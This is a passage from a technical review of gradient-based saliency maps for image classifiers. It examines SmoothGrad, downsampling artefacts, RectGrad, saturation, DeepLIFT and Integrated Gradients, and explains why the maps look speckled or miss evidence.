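In 18-layer residual networks trained for low curvature, which should make the gradient change slowly, this ratio was about ten times smaller than in standard ones. *SAM* (2020) similarly compared ordinary classifiers with robust ones, which are trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. After random noise was added, the robust classifiers' maps stayed much closer to the originals than the ordinary classifiers' maps did, by all three measures.

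*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proposes a way of training networks to keep their attributions stable when the image changes slightly. In networks trained this way, ReLUs were less likely to switch on or off when the image changed. We would expect this if switching causes the instability, although the training could have changed other things too.

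### How SmoothGrad averages the gradient

If the gradient at one exact image is erratic, an obvious remedy is to average it over many similar images. SmoothGrad does this by adding noise to the photograph, computing the gradient, and repeating with new noise:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇y_c(x + ε_k).

Here n is the number of noisy copies, and each ε_k is a newly drawn image of Gaussian noise whose values have standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's slope only with slopes at the same pixel in other noisy copies, so it doesn't blur the map across neighbouring pixels.

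The result is, up to sampling error, the exact gradient of a different function. Define a blurred score as the average score over all noisy copies of the photograph, ȳ_c(x) = E[y_c(x + ε)]. If we shift x slightly, every noisy copy shifts by the same amount, so the slope of the average score is the average of the slopes:

∇ȳ_c(x) = E[∇y_c(x + ε)].

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the slope and the average can be exchanged like this if the gradient doesn't grow too fast as the input gets larger. A ReLU network meets this condition because it has only finitely many linear pieces.

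In the one-variable example, blurring with σ = 0.5 gives slopes of about 0.04 at x = 0.99 and 0.01 at x = 1.01. The original slopes there were 1 and −1, so the jump has nearly disappeared. But the new slopes describe the broad shape of the function, which has a peak at x = 1, rather than the effect of a tiny change in x on the original score.

The identity holds only if we average the slopes with their signs. If we take absolute values first, the example gives an average of about 0.98 at both points, as if the blurred score were steep where it is nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that averaging absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model.

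A smoother activation function can have a related effect. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposes replacing each ReLU with a softplus, which rounds off ReLU's kink, when computing the explanation. The paper proves a theorem that connects this replacement to SmoothGrad for a network with a single ReLU. Both methods also made maps much harder to manipulate through imperceptible changes to the image.

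SmoothGrad users have to choose the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies n. Smilkov and colleagues preferred σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged both by eye, and found that the best noise level varied between photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still uses 10% noise and 50 copies to make its heatmaps less noisy and more visually appealing.

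On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 10% has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the single-pixel experiment used the same scale, this is ten times its noise level, and the noise is visible. SmoothGrad would then average over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which Smilkov and colleagues showed that the derivative fluctuates.

### Whether a smoothed map is more faithful

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that raw maps look noisy because the derivative fluctuates, and they offer SmoothGrad's cleaner-looking maps as support. They add that the improvement could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. In their pictures, SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

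More generally, the improvement from averaging doesn't establish why the original map was noisy, because averaging suppresses anything that varies independently between the noisy copies, whether or not it is meaningful. With 50 copies, it shrinks such variation by a factor of √50, or about seven. If the network relies on a fine texture that the noise destroys differently in each copy, the smoothed map would look better but lose a real part of the explanation.

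Blurring the finished map can also clean it up, without averaging over noisy copies of the image as SmoothGrad does. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two approaches on a test that joins photographs of different classes into a grid and checks whether the map for a class falls on the right photograph. It applied them to two gradient-based methods, one that multiplies each pixel by its gradient and one that averages gradients along a path from a baseline image. Blurring gave significantly better localization than SmoothGrad, except for the multiplication method on an 18-layer residual network. The test used SmoothGrad's best noise level but only 15 noisy copies per image. Blurring a finished map leaves the network's gradients as erratic as before, so a better map afterwards isn't evidence that erratic gradients were the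 problem.

SmoothGrad makes saliency maps somewhat more stable between networks. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two 50-layer residual networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. For raw gradients, the 500 brightest pixels of the two maps overlapped by 6% (the pixels in both sets divided by the pixels in either). SmoothGrad with 15% noise and 100 copies doubled this to 12%. Two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture would overlap by only about 0.5%, so even the raw maps have something in common. But even with SmoothGrad, most of the brightest pixels depend on which photographs the network was trained on.

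Smoothing also moved the maps further from the raw gradient, and the distance grew with the noise level. Ye and Farnia call this a loss of "fidelity", meaning closeness to the raw map. They prove upper bounds for both effects, although for ordinary training the stability bound assumes an activation function without kinks, which excludes the ReLU. They recommend less smoothing for finding out why a network misclassified a picture, because the peculiarities of that network matter there, and more smoothing for discovering patterns in the data.

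Fidelity here means closeness to the raw gradient, which is different from faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model computes. A map could move away from the raw gradient and become a better guide to which parts of the image contributed to the score. Testing whether this happens requires a standard other than the raw gradient.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) provides a minimal test of this kind, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checks whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the method can't be explaining what the network has learned. Raw-gradient maps pass, and Ye and Farnia report that SmoothGrad does too. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a very misleading map could also pass.

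A smoothed map explains a smoothed function, which *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats as a surrogate for the network. The paper measures how much fine, rapidly varying detail the surrogate and the network each have, and uses the gap as its measure of unfaithfulness. This shows how much faithfulness a simpler map loses, but it counts all lost detail as unfaithfulness, including any that doesn't affect the prediction.

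Other recent work tries to compute the smoothed gradient more precisely or faster. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, find that SmoothGrad introduces noise when users set σ by hand or by rule of thumb, and they link this noise to samples outside the valid range of pixel values. For example, about half the noisy copies of a fully white pixel are brighter than white. Hill and colleagues' method, SmoothDiff, splits the average gradient into parts and smooths only at the nonlinearities, which avoids sampling noisy copies of the whole network's gradient. They report a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. Both methods still estimate the gradient of the blurred score, not of the original score.

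Training can also smooth the network itself. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing of the feature maps. In its evaluation, 65 graduate students rated whether the maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure how convincing a map is, which may have little to do with its faithfulness. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so its cleaner gradients don't show whether the speckle in the old classifier's map meant anything.

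Why the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images is still an open question. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) says that the principle behind the noise that smoothing removes is unknown, and that nobody can therefore guarantee that the smoothed gradient faithfully represents the original.

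## Why neighbouring pixels in one map get unrelated values

A gradient that jumps between nearly identical images could still give a smooth map for each of them. Suppose a score applies the zigzag function y = A − 2B + 2C from the previous section to the average brightness of a picture with n pixels. A tiny change in brightness can flip the function's slope from 1 to −1. This changes the gradient at every pixel from 1/n to −1/n, so the map is a uniform grey before and after. In contrast, a linear score whose weights alternate between 1 and 0 from pixel to pixel has the same checkerboard gradient for every picture.

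Shattered gradients therefore can't explain the grain of a single map on their own. Something must also make the slopes of neighbouring pixels differ.

### ReLUs that switch on and off across the picture

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so moving one pixel to the side is somewhat like making a small change to the image. A ReLU that is on at one position may be off at the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyses a network that sums the ReLU outputs of a single random convolution. In that network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active outputs.

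Consider a filter that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the right. In a row of pixels with values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, its only positive output is at the step from 3 to 1, and the slopes of that output with respect to the six pixels are 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0. Neighbouring pixels have equal slopes except around the edge. A photograph of fur has small edges almost everywhere, so its neighbouring pixels often have different slopes.

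Taking a gradient also exaggerates small, rapid variations in the score, as Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Their theorem concerns how the score varies as one pixel's value changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing this with variation across the picture, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why neighbouring pixels differ.

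*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* measures a map's grain with a Fourier transform, which splits the map into waves. Low frequencies are broad patches, and the highest frequencies alternate from pixel to pixel. By the paper's theorem, when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network whose score changes more sharply also gives maps with more high-frequency content. The paper advises caution because the proof uses an idealized model of a trained network. The proof also treats the picture as continuous rather than divided into pixels.

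To test the prediction, the paper compares convolutional networks trained with ReLUs and otherwise identical ones trained with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU. It measures a map's grain as its average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the raw maps of 1,000 images averaged 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with a softplus version, on the paper's scale. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's average only to 0.286.

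To keep the comparison fair, training stopped once a network reached 60% validation accuracy. Without this cap, the rounded networks were less accurate and the trend was less clear. The trend did not hold in vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. Their average was 0.239 with ReLUs and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth alternative, although the theory predicts more grain with ReLUs.

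Other comparisons in the same paper suggest that grain and shattering are different problems. Shattering gets worse with depth, but depth hardly changed the frequencies in the maps. Batch normalization slows shattering in residual networks, yet it made the maps considerably grainier. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect on grain, although Smilkov and colleagues thought it made maps look cleaner.

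### Max-pooling and strided convolutions

Downsampling, the shrinking of feature maps inside the network, can make the slopes of neighbouring cells unequal even if the signal from the layer above is perfectly smooth. Suppose a 2 by 2 max-pooling step shrinks the 4 by 4 feature map below to 2 by 2, and a backward signal of 1 arrives for each of the four windows:

| Row | Feature map | Max-pooling returns | Average-pooling returns |
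|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 2 | 1, 2, 6, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 7, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4 | 4, 1, 5, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

Max-pooling turns the uniform signal into four isolated dots. Average-pooling, which replaces a window with its mean, divides the signal equally and keeps it uniform. If VGG-16 consisted only of its five max-poolings, each cell of the final 7 by 7 grid would send its signal to only one of 1,024 pixels. The convolutions in between spread the signal out again, but not necessarily evenly.

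Many later networks, including residual networks, also downsample with strided convolutions. A filter with stride 2 moves two cells at a time. If it is three cells wide, it covers the cells along a row alternately once and twice, and the cells in a grid one, two or four times. With all weights and arriving signals equal to 1, the slopes form a regular pattern of ones, twos and fours. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces such patterns to the backward pass of a strided convolution, which is a transposed convolution. Transposed convolutions cause the same checkerboards when networks use them to enlarge feature maps.

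Neighbouring pixels can get different gradients even without uneven overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves across a uniform image with stride 2. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so every 2 by 2 block has three gradients of 1 and one of −1. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in two common residual networks, where a 1 by 1 filter with stride 2 skips three quarters of its input cells, which therefore get no gradient through that layer.

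In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured where fine detail, or high-frequency content, appears in the gradient as it travels back to the pixels. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient at each layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. High-frequency content jumped at the downsampling steps and stayed roughly level between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps don't depend on what a network has learned. The jumps became much smaller when average-pooling replaced the downsampling steps.

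In ResNet50, this replacement removed strided convolutions as well as max-pooling. VGG-16 has no strided convolutions, so it better isolates the effect of max-pooling, and its results were similar. Max-pooling added fine detail to the gradient, while average-pooling reduced it. The trained network's convolutions seemed to smooth the gradient between poolings, but not enough to undo the jumps. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which barely shrinks the feature map, added less detail than a stride of 2, and a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2.

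These measurements show that downsampling makes the gradient grainier in both trained and untrained networks, but not how much of the speckle in the final map is due to downsampling.

The slopes correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, though papers often call the resulting patterns artefacts. Herdt and colleagues found a hint that the unevenness also matters for larger changes. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with ordinary convolutions around a smooth downsampling step, and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones. A ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and maps computed at its hidden layers became smoother.

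Herdt and colleagues then compared the maps of the original and modified networks with two common tests. The deletion test greys out pixels, starting with the brightest in the map, and a good map makes the class probability fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred picture in the same order, and a good map makes the probability rise quickly. With DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline image, the average insertion score improved by 2% but the deletion score got 12% worse. They suggest that, because of the strides, the original networks may really rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case a smoother map would hide a real property of those networks.

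### Removing high frequencies from the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues take the opposite view, that the fine detail is uninformative and should be removed. Their method, FORGrad, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient and removes all frequencies above a cutoff. They define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. For each network and explanation method, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others.

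For ResNet50, filtering raised this score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the raw-gradient map and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM scored 0.31. The improvement was smaller for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. This is expected if downsampling causes much of the high-frequency content.

Filtering didn't improve the raw map on a second measure of faithfulness, where its result went from 0.40 to 0.39. This measure replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline and checks whether the class score falls most for the sets the map rates most important. Muzellec and colleagues blame a bias in the measure, since random speckle got 0.31 on it and random smooth blobs only 0.14. Their preferred measure gave both kinds of random map a result close to zero.

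They also tested whether the filtered gradient still predicts how the network responds to small changes in the image. It did almost as well as the full gradient, and much better than a gradient of zeros or a shuffled one. They conclude that the high frequencies carry no information, but the result depends on the changes used. If a change is smooth across the picture, the fine detail in the gradient cancels out of the prediction, so removing it makes no difference. Only changes that contain fine detail can show whether the network responds to it.

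The filtered map's better insertion and deletion scores show that it better ranks pixels by how much their presence or absence affects the prediction. This effect is closer to contribution than to sensitivity, so the detail removed by filtering may still describe the network's sensitivity correctly.

### Features that have nothing to do with the class

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise to the forward pass instead. They propose that features pass through a network's ReLUs whether or not they matter for the decision, so pixels all over the background keep active paths to the score and get nonzero gradients.

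Kim and colleagues tested whether a map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values and trained a small convolutional network on the result. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the patch covers about a tenth of each. Test accuracy was 73.1%, against 74.6% without the patch. The network's raw-gradient maps were nonzero inside the patch, consistently across the test images. Kim and colleagues looked only at the patch's inner 8 by 8 pixels, because the first layer's filters mix the outer ones with the rest of the image.

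In the quantitative version of Kim and colleagues' experiment, every image had the same patch, so the patch couldn't help the network tell one class from another. Its pixels were still bright in the saliency map, so bright pixels are not always evidence for a class. This is what Kim and colleagues mean when they call the maps untruthful. The map did show sensitivity correctly, because changing the patch slightly would have changed the score. Training didn't penalize this sensitivity, since the patch never varied. Using a new random patch for every image would be a harder test of their hypothesis, because training would then penalize the network for responding to the patch.

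Their next experiment tested whether features in the background matter less than features on the object. They took 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, and marked the object in each. Then they switched off background or object activations in the intermediate layers, a few at a time, and averaged the results over 50 random orders. They tracked the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Switching off object features reduced this gap more than switching off background features did.

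The hypothesis also requires the less relevant background features to be active about as often as the object features. Kim and colleagues judged this by eye from pictures of feature maps and left a count for later work. So there is good evidence that background features matter less, but only weak evidence that they are active about as often.

They also propose that noise accumulates during backpropagation. In a larger network, Inception V4, irrelevant regions had fairly small gradients in the upper layers but were bright in the map of the input image. They argue that backpropagation multiplies the signal at every layer, so the noise grows exponentially. But multiplication enlarges the relevant signal too. If an irrelevant slope of 0.01 and a relevant slope of 1 both double at each of ten layers, they end up at about 10 and 1,000, and the noise is still a hundredth of the relevant signal.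 The map gets noisier only if the irrelevant part grows faster than the relevant part, and the pictures of intermediate layers don't measure the two growth rates.

### The RectGrad rule

Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, stops signals through unimportant units at every layer. Where ordinary backpropagation requires only that a unit's output a be positive, RectGrad passes a signal R back through the unit only if

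a · R > τ,

where the threshold τ is a chosen percentile of these products in that layer. They give an example with four units whose outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and whose slopes are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Ordinary backpropagation blocks only the last unit, because its output is zero. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a threshold that admits one unit keeps the second. The fourth has the largest slope but adds nothing to the score, and the third lowers it.

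Multiplying a unit's output by its slope estimates the unit's contribution, as in the investment example. RectGrad uses this contribution to decide which slopes to pass back. At the pixels, it multiplies the remaining slopes by the pixel values and keeps only the positive products.

Most of their comparisons set the threshold at the 98th percentile, so only 2% of the products in a layer passed. The resulting maps were less bright in the background and varied less between neighbouring pixels than the raw maps. Discarding so many products will usually make a map look cleaner, whatever caused the noise.

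A better test is to replace the pixels that a map ranks highest, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5568 for the raw-gradient map and 0.5562 for a random ranking. Lower is better, so the raw map did no better than chance. But Kim and colleagues report thresholding the competing maps in their quantitative experiments to make them as sparse as RectGrad's, which may have erased much of the raw map's ranking before the test.

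### Whether the speckle is faithful

Before offering their own explanation, Smilkov and colleagues mention the possibility that raw maps are right and that pixels scattered across the picture are central to the decision. A network could well work this way, because texture gives many weak cues, each spread over a few pixels, and a classifier can add them up.

The most suggestive evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from training images altered slightly to make its error as large as possible. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained 18-layer residual networks this way on three collections of photographs. These networks produced sparser maps than ordinary networks did, and the maps followed the outlines of objects. The published comparison mainly uses SmoothGrad, but Zhang and Zhu report that raw gradients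 led to the same conclusion.

The networks also used different cues. Zhang and Zhu repainted test photographs in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes, and counted how many of the previously correct answers survived:

| Network | Tiny ImageNet, original photographs | Tiny ImageNet, repainted | Caltech-256, original photographs | Caltech-256, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
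| Ordinary | 72% | 7% | 83% | 17% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 60% | 7% | 69% | 10% |
| Adversarially trained | 54% | 19% | 66% | 20% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the comparison included an undertrained network that was also less accurate on them. That network didn't get better at recognizing repainted objects, which means lower accuracy doesn't explain the adversarially trained network's shift from texture to shape.

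The ordinary and adversarially trained networks have the same layers, and Zhang and Zhu made both sets of maps in the same way, so the difference between the maps must come from what the networks learned. Downsampling can't be the whole explanation for the speckle, since the adversarially trained networks have the same downsampling steps and their maps are cleaner. If an ordinary network relies more on texture, some of the speckle in its map could well accurately reflect that.

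But adversarial training would be expected to clean up the maps even if the speckle were useless. For changes of at most ε to each pixel value, the largest possible increase in the training loss L is approximately

ε · Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|.

Training against such changes therefore penalizes the total size of the slopes, whether or not they belong to useful cues. Zhang and Zhu computed their maps from the log-probability of a class. For the correct class, this is the negative of the loss, so their maps show almost exactly what the training had suppressed. The cleaner maps are good evidence of how the two models differ, but they don't show whether the ordinary model's speckle was noise or evidence for the class.

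Kim and colleagues cite the cleaner maps of adversarially trained networks to support their hypothesis, since such networks might filter out irrelevant features. They take the corner experiment as evidence against the view that the speckle is faithful. The experiment refutes the strongest version of that view, in which every bright pixel is important to the decision. They add that the experiment doesn't imply that all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

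### How to tell the causes apart

The causes can act together, and the experiments so far have mostly varied one at a time in different networks:

| Proposed cause | What experiments have shown | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kinks in the ReLU | Rounding them off reduced grain in small convolutional networks | Whether this holds for larger networks at full accuracy |
| Downsampling | It adds fine detail to the gradient, even in untrained networks | Its share of the grain in the final map |
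| Irrelevant features | Uninformative pixels can be bright | How much of the speckle they cause, and whether it grows faster than the relevant signal |
| Scattered but real cues | Adversarial training changes both the cues and the maps | Whether isolated bright pixels contribute to the score |

To separate the effects of pooling, activation function and training method, one could train the same network in all eight combinations of max-pooling or average-pooling, ReLU or softplus, and ordinary or adversarial training. If all eight reached similar accuracy, comparing the spatial frequencies in their raw gradient maps would show how much pixel-level noise each choice adds and whether the effects overlap.

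That experiment would still not settle whether the speckle is faithful. A further test could take isolated bright pixels from an ordinary network's raw map and an equal number of dim pixels right beside them, then separately replace each set with the average colour of its surroundings. The test would have to replace many pixels at once, because a single weak cue may have too little effect to measure. If the class score fell much further when the bright pixels were replaced, the speckle would mark real contributions. If it fell about equally in both cases, the speckle would show little more than how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel.

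## How saturation hides evidence from the gradient

A raw-gradient map can also be dark at pixels that contribute a lot to the score. If a network has already found plenty of evidence for a cat, a little more or less of it may barely change the score, so the gradients at those pixels are close to zero. Papers on saliency maps call this saturation.

### Two cues when one is enough

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with a network that has two inputs and one ReLU:

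y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

Let x₁ = 1 if the photograph shows striped fur, let x₂ = 1 if it shows pointed ears, and let y be the cat score.

| Fur x₁ | Ears x₂ | Input to the ReLU | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With both cues present, the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero, so the raw-gradient map is black. Multiplying each input by its slope leaves the map black, because 1 × 0 is still 0. Covering one cue at a time doesn't reveal the evidence either, because the score stays at 1. Only removing both cues shows that they matter, because the score falls from 1 to 0.

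Zero is the correct sensitivity here because a tiny change in either cue has no effect on the score. But it is badly wrong as a measure of the cues' contribution, because together they account for the whole score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the same method, warned that gradient-based maps can mislead where the local gradient is zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input version, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero. They use this to motivate a requirement that if an input differs from its baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. They call this requirement "Sensitivity", although it concerns what this report calls contribution. Covering up the input would reveal its effect in their example,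 but that method fails on the example with two cues, as the gradient does.

Both examples need their constant terms to saturate. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the score, so the score can't level off as all the inputs grow from zero in proportion.

### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input that the user chooses. It then replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the calculation for the two cues goes as follows:

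1. The input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio is ½, whereas the slope at (1, 1) is 0.
3. The ReLU's output enters y with a weight of −1, and each cue enters the ReLU's input with a weight of −1.

Multiplying along the path gives (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½ for each cue. Each cue differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes ½, and together they account for the full change in y. Like ordinary backpropagation, DeepLIFT handles all the pixels in one backward pass.

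Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses ordinary gradients but computes them at many points on a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The credit for input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). For the two cues, this line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its points are (α, α) and the input to the ReLU is 1 − 2α. The ReLU is on until α = ½, so both slopes are 1 up to that point and 0 after it. The average slope is therefore ½, each cue gets 0.5, and the sum is again 1.

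The credits add up to y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough to bring the total credit within 5% of y(x) − y(x′), and they advise users to check that it is.

Completeness doesn't determine how the credit is divided. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 first and x₂ afterwards would give x₁ all the credit, because the score has already levelled off by the time x₂ starts to rise. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

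They also object that DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

These two networks have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, the DeepLIFT rule above gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on the gradient of the function.

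If the score is the smaller of two inputs and both start from zero, Integrated Gradients and the DeepLIFT rule above give all the credit to the smaller input, although the score depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading and propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar equal split and think the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

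### What happens as a photograph brightens from black

To test whether trained networks saturate, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, 2016) scaled the brightness of 30 random ImageNet photographs from zero to normal and ran them through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had already levelled off at a fifth of normal brightness (α = 0.2). It levelled off this early even when its final value was well below 1.

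The softmax can't be the only cause of saturation, because the class scores fed into it and the activations of intermediate layers also levelled off. For a photograph of a reflex camera, the average size of the gradient was large at low brightness and nearly zero at full brightness. But this was the gradient of the probability, which the softmax alone shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured the class score itself along the path from a grey baseline to each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs. On average, the score had made 90% of its rise by α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. In the paper's example, a photograph of a harvester, the gradient was largest while the score was rising, but it stayed well above zero once the score was almost flat.

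A flat score and a large gradient are compatible. The rate at which the score changes along the line is

dy/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂y/∂x_i,

and this sum can be near zero because every slope is near zero, as with the two cues, or because positive and negative terms cancel. The flat curves therefore don't prove that the slopes at the important pixels have vanished. A classifier that tolerates dim photographs would also have a nearly flat score along this line, even if it still needed each of its cues. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves expect the network to be robust to changes in brightness.

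Tests on individual pixels give more direct evidence. In the camera photograph, most of the bright pixels in the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They then ranked the pixels of 150 photographs by Integrated Gradients and by the raw gradient, and blacked out the top 5,000 from each ranking. The probability fell further with Integrated Gradients. In 82 of 100 photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, Integrated Gradients also put a larger share of its credit inside the box than the raw gradient did.

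These results suggest that the raw gradient misses evidence, but saturation may not be the whole reason. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel values, which the raw-gradient maps in the comparison did not do. Blacking out a pixel also returns it to the black baseline from which Integrated Gradients measures contributions, so the test favours that method.

Shrikumar and colleagues made a fairer comparison on handwritten digits. They erased the pixels that each method ranked as most important for telling an 8 from a 3 or a 6, then measured how far the scores moved towards the other digit. Integrated Gradients did about as well as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. They inferred that saturation is uncommon on these digits, which would leave Integrated Gradients little to correct.

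### Missing evidence and speckle

Saturation explains why a map can be dark where the evidence is, and papers often use it to explain the speckle as well. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, write that saliency maps are noisy "due to shattering gradients and saturation". Kim and colleagues object that nobody had rigorously verified either as a cause of noise. In their account, the saturation hypothesis explains why informative features are missing from a map.

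Saturation can still make existing speckle more visible. Adding two background pixels to the earlier example shows how:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.1x₃ − 0.1x₄.

If all four inputs are equal, the two background terms cancel and the score is the same as before.

| | Fur x₁ | Ears x₂ | Background x₃ | Background x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope when all inputs are 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Brightness, with the maximum set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
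| Slope when all inputs are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Brightness, with the maximum set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The background slopes are the same in both cases. They look ten times as bright in the second map only because the software rescales each map to its own maximum, and the slopes that set the first map's maximum are gone.

The camera photograph fits this pattern. At low brightness, the steepest slopes were on the camera. As brightness increased, the area above the camera became more prominent while the average slope shrank. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that each of their pictures shows only how importance is distributed among the pixels, not how large it is.

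Rescaling has this effect only if saturation shrinks the gradients at the evidence pixels more than those in the background. If it shrank every gradient by the same factor, the rescaled map would look the same as it did without saturation.

### Why Integrated Gradients maps are still grainy

In the last row of the table, Integrated Gradients restores credit to the two cues, but the background pixels still receive credit. Completeness can't prevent this because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, and the background pixels' 0.1 and −0.1 cancel.

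The background gets relatively more credit if the cues saturate early. Suppose all four inputs were 5 instead of 1. The score would level off a tenth of the way along the line. The cues would still get 0.5 each, but the background pixels would get 0.5 and −0.5 because their slopes contribute along the whole line.

Miglani and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They split each line at the point where the score had made 90% of its rise and computed the credits for the two stretches separately. The second stretch accounts for only 10% of the change in the score, but its credits looked noisier and were larger overall. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, they were larger by a factor of 2.5 in Inception-v3, 1.8 in ResNet-50 and 1.7 in VGG-19. The complete Integrated Gradients map resembled the map from the second stretch more than the one from the first.

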